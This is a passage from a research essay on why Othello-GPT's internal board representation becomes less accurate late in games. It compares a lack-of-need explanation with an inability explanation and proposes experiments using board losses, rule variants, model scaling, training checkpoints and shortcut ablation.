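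In the chess models of Balogh and Jelasity, a board loss made the last-layer board almost perfect with little effect on the predicted moves. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) reports a different result for recurrent networks trained to predict the next state of an environment. Adding a loss on linear probes' errors in reading the state also improved the networks' predictions, which kept improving, on average over 20 training runs per weight, as the weight on this loss rose to 64. If a board loss improved Othello-GPT's late moves in the same way, that would count against the no-need explanation, because a more accurate board would have been useful to the model and ordinary training had failed to produce it.

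The models in *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) have to predict only the state of a chess game. After every move, they output the contents of all 64 squares, whose turn it is and other details such as castling rights, so the need to compute the state is as high as it can be throughout the game. Even so, transformers with about 3 and 8 million parameters did much worse than recurrent networks of similar size. This suggests that needing the state doesn't overcome every limit on a small transformer, though these two had only one and two layers.

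Researchers can also lower the demand for an accurate board. Rofin and colleagues trained an Othello model in the myopic way described earlier, so that training couldn't reward computation at earlier positions for helping later predictions. Probes then read the board much less accurately than in a normally trained model. This suggests that the need to predict later moves helps to maintain the board. But myopic training also prevents the model from learning some computations that use several layers and positions, and the myopic model predicted moves less well. The worse board could therefore come from a loss of ability.

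Nobody seems to have trained Othello-GPT with a board loss and reported accuracy by move number. Among the Othello experiments, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* comes closest. It fine-tuned models to output the board, and its Mamba models still struggled to get every square right, but it doesn't report late positions separately.

### Change the difficulty

Late positions differ in how hard they are to compute. Researchers could compare positions that have the same number of empty squares and legal moves but were reached through different numbers of flips. Accuracy should be lower after many flips if the model can't compute difficult boards, but the number of flips shouldn't matter if the board is inaccurate only because the model doesn't need it to be accurate.

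A disc that has flipped often may also have flipped recently, and a recent flip may be easier to track because few moves have happened since. So the positions should also match on the time since the last flip.

Cao and colleagues closely matched positions to compare a move that flips one disc with a move that leaves it alone. In the strictest pairs, the second move places and flips discs only on squares that share no line with that disc. The researchers took 40 pairs from each move number between 10 and 34, because the move number was the strongest unwanted influence on the results. Extending the comparison to move 58 would show whether the model's response to a flip weakens late in the game. Strict pairs may be hard to find that late, since fewer legal moves remain.

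Finding that the number of flips has no effect on the internal board's accuracy would not rule out that the model is unable to compute the board. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) notes that a transformer can combine some updates, so it doesn't always need another layer for each step. Many flips in a row might therefore be no harder to track than a few, while a single flip that depends on distant discs could be very hard.

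Researchers could also start games from partly filled boards. Othello-GPT reads only moves, so this requires a new model that reads the starting board as extra tokens. When ten squares are empty, the model could have seen either all 50 moves from the usual start, or a starting board with 44 discs and the 10 moves that followed. If both games reach the same position, the model needs the same information about the board to predict the remaining moves, but the second game has a much shorter history.

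If the model is unable to track the board accurately over a long game, it should be much more accurate with the shorter history. If its accuracy depends only on whether it needs the information, it should be equally accurate with both histories. The model can copy many colours directly from the starting board, which would confound the comparison, so the test should count only discs that flipped during the last 10 moves.

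*Beyond Surface Alignment* did something similar with language models, which performed better when they started from an intermediate state. In chess, Walker and Lyons separated the effect of unusual positions from the effect of game length by cutting random games to the same lengths as human ones. They found further failures with the original, longer games, and these sometimes changed which architecture did best. The models had to output the full state at every step, so they didn't fail because they had little need to compute it. No equivalent experiment seems to exist for Othello.

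### Change the rules of the game

Chawla, Hall and Lovato created the variants in *MetaOthello* to study how one transformer handles several sets of rules. The variants could also help show whether Othello-GPT's internal board grows less accurate late in the game because the model doesn't need to compute it or because it can't. Each game has a starting board, a rule for which moves are legal and a rule for how a move changes the board. The researchers trained a separate model on each game.

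| Game | Legal moves | What happens to outflanked discs | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Must outflank | All flip | 0.995 |
| NoMidFlip | Must outflank | Only the two outermost in each row flip | 0.988 |
| DelFlank | Must be next to one of the player's own discs | All disappear | 0.997 |

The prediction score adjusts for the number of legal moves, which differs between the games:

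α = 1 − KL(*P*‖*Q*) / KL(*P*‖*U*)

*P* is the true distribution of next moves, *Q* is the model's prediction and *U* gives every move the same probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. A perfect prediction scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.

NoMidFlip has the same legal-move rule as Classic, and its board also fills up steadily, so the need to know disc colours should fall similarly late in the game. If fewer flips make the board easier to compute, the inability explanation predicts a smaller late drop in accuracy than in Classic, while the no-need explanation predicts about the same drop.

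But fewer flips don't necessarily make the board easier to compute. In Classic, every disc in an outflanked row takes the mover's colour, whereas in NoMidFlip, a row of three or more keeps the opponent's colour in the middle. Local rules like the one for A4 would therefore fail more often in NoMidFlip. The NoMidFlip model also falls 0.012 short of a perfect score, compared with 0.005 for the Classic model. Researchers should therefore measure the difficulty directly, for example by training networks to output each game's board.

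DelFlank changes the demand more. A filled square can become empty again, so the list of moves no longer directly shows which squares are empty, and the board doesn't fill up steadily. Late in a sequence, the model still has to track which discs have disappeared. Colours are simpler, because a disc keeps its colour until it disappears. If low demand causes the late drop in Classic, the drop should be smaller in DelFlank, at least in accuracy on which squares are empty. If long histories are the problem, accuracy should still fall as the move number rises, because each deletion can depend on earlier ones.

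The comparison is imperfect because DelFlank also has a different starting board and legal-move rule. Its games can last much longer than 60 moves, but the training data includes only the first 60. The researchers also trained each model only once. The code, models and probes are public, so one could compare accuracy by move number across the three games without any new training. *MetaOthello* gives accuracy by move number for NoMidFlip boards in a mixed model, but doesn't use the variants to test whether demand or difficulty explains the late drop in accuracy.

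Chawla, Hall and Lovato do report one result about an unneeded board. They trained another model on both Classic and DelFlank and gave it move sequences that are legal in both games. Long sequences of this kind almost never come from DelFlank. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, about 19 should still be legal in Classic after 10 moves, and at most one after 12. The model therefore predicts best by treating a longer sequence as Classic.

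In layer 5, probes read the Classic board from these sequences with about 99% accuracy, but the DelFlank board with only 67.1%. Probes read the DelFlank board well on ordinary DelFlank games, so the model has weights that can compute it. When the researchers pushed the layer 2 activations towards DelFlank, accuracy on the DelFlank board rose to 77.4%. So a transformer can leave a board inaccurate when the board is almost useless for its predictions, even though it can partly compute that board. But the training data contains almost no DelFlank games with sequences like these, so some of the errors could come from too little training on them.

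### Change the model's size or training

If Othello-GPT has too few layers to compute the late board, a deeper model should stay accurate for longer. If Othello followed the pattern that Merrill and Sabharwal found for permutations, a drop in accuracy that starts near move 30 with 8 layers would start near move 60 with 13. If the model instead has no need to compute the late board, extra depth should make little difference to its accuracy on late discs that affect no remaining move.

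A larger model might compute the late board more accurately even if the smaller model was able to compute it, because extra capacity lowers *c*, the penalty for computing a disc in the trade-off formula. A better board in a larger model would therefore be evidence against a pure lack of need, but it wouldn't separate inability from a trade-off. To separate those two, researchers could train the original eight-layer model with an added loss term for board errors. If its late board becomes accurate, eight layers are enough to compute it.

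An experiment should vary depth and width separately. Walker and Lyons compared four sizes, from one layer with vectors of 128 numbers to six layers with vectors of 512, but depth and width increased together, so their results can't show which of the two helped. Hazineh and colleagues varied the depth of Othello models but reported accuracy averaged over whole games.

Training the model for longer might help more with new games than with more passes over the same ones. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) trained transformers to compose permutations of three objects, and they fitted the training sequences but failed on new ones. Two types of recurrent network could track sequences of 1,000 steps. If Othello-GPT's late accuracy keeps rising with new games, the original model's errors were at least partly a training failure.

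Rofin and colleagues describe another useful change, which they call *untied training*. The network uses one set of weights before a chosen position and another set after it, but later positions can still attend to earlier ones. They tried this only on two simple artificial tasks. In Othello, the split could come at move 30:

- If depth is the limit, the late drop should remain, because the number of layers is the same.
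- If there is a trade-off between early and late positions, late discs that matter should improve, because the late weights no longer have to serve early positions.
- If low demand is the cause, late discs that don't matter should probably get worse, because they lose the training signal from early positions where such discs do matter.

Each set of weights learns from only about half of the positions, which is a confound. The late weights would need enough extra training to make up for this.

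### Follow the model through training

As Nanda and colleagues originally worded them, the two explanations imply different orders of events during training. If the model doesn't need to compute the board late in the game, the shortcut should appear before the late-game board stops improving. If the model can't compute it, the shortcut should appear afterward, as a replacement.

To test this, researchers would save checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in training, and train new probes on each one. They would measure how accurate the internal board is late in the game, separately for discs that matter and discs that don't. To measure how much the model uses the shortcut, they could count how often it correctly predicts a late move that would be illegal on its internal board. A model that relied only on its board could not do this regularly, unless the probe misread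 the board.

If a shortcut appeared before the internal board stopped improving, that would still be weak evidence that the shortcut was the cause. Networks often learn simple patterns first, and the model can find the empty squares with one layer of attention, so a simple shortcut would probably appear early under either explanation. It would be more informative if the board stopped improving before any shortcut appeared, because that would rule out the shortcut as the cause.

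Researchers could get closer to the cause by training two copies of the network from a checkpoint saved just before the late-game board stops improving. One copy would continue ordinary training, and the other would train with an added loss that penalizes errors in the internal board. If the late-game board keeps improving in the second copy, the network hadn't reached the limit of its ability.

Rofin and colleagues traced the training signal in a small language model trained on children's stories and saw pre-caching begin to affect one feature partway through training. Applying their method to late discs in Othello could also show whether the training signal fades before or after the model's accuracy on those discs levels off.

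Rofin and colleagues' published Othello results sum the signal over all of training. They cover 16 central squares at every fourth move, and the estimates for individual moves are noisy. Later in the game, the signal from the next move seems to matter less relative to the signal from future moves, which would fit the idea that the current prediction needs the board less. Rofin and colleagues say they need more experiments to be sure. Nobody appears to have used checkpoints to compare when the shortcut and the late-game board develop during training.

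### Disable the shortcut

The last experiment would switch off the neurons that make up the shortcut and test whether the model can still predict late moves from its board. If it can, it was able to use the board all along. If the predictions get much worse, the model depended on the shortcut.

Neither result would explain why the board is inaccurate. Switching off neurons doesn't give the remaining weights a better way to compute the board, so the model would fail whether it had never needed an accurate late board or couldn't compute one. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to keep the shortcut switched off and continue training. The late board should then improve if it was inaccurate only because the model didn't need it. If the model can't compute the board accurately, the board should stay inaccurate, and the predicted moves should remain worse than before the shortcut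 was switched off, unless the model finds another shortcut.

This experiment isn't possible yet, because nobody has identified a complete shortcut. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes neurons that researchers could switch off, but most of them read the board, so removing them would also damage the board route. If later layers compensate for the missing neurons, which is called self-repair, stable predictions won't show which route the model used. Researchers would need to compare the results with those from switching off the same number of other neurons, and check whether late-game predictions become more sensitive to edits to the internal board.

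*MetaOthello* shows that the choice of test positions matters too. In the model trained on Classic and NoMidFlip, the researchers switched off a small circuit that determines which rules apply. The total probability on valid moves fell only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but the probability on moves valid only in the wrong game rose from 0.01% to 1.15%. An average over all late moves could also hide a shortcut's effect in Othello-GPT, so the test should focus on positions where the shortcut and the internal board predict different moves.
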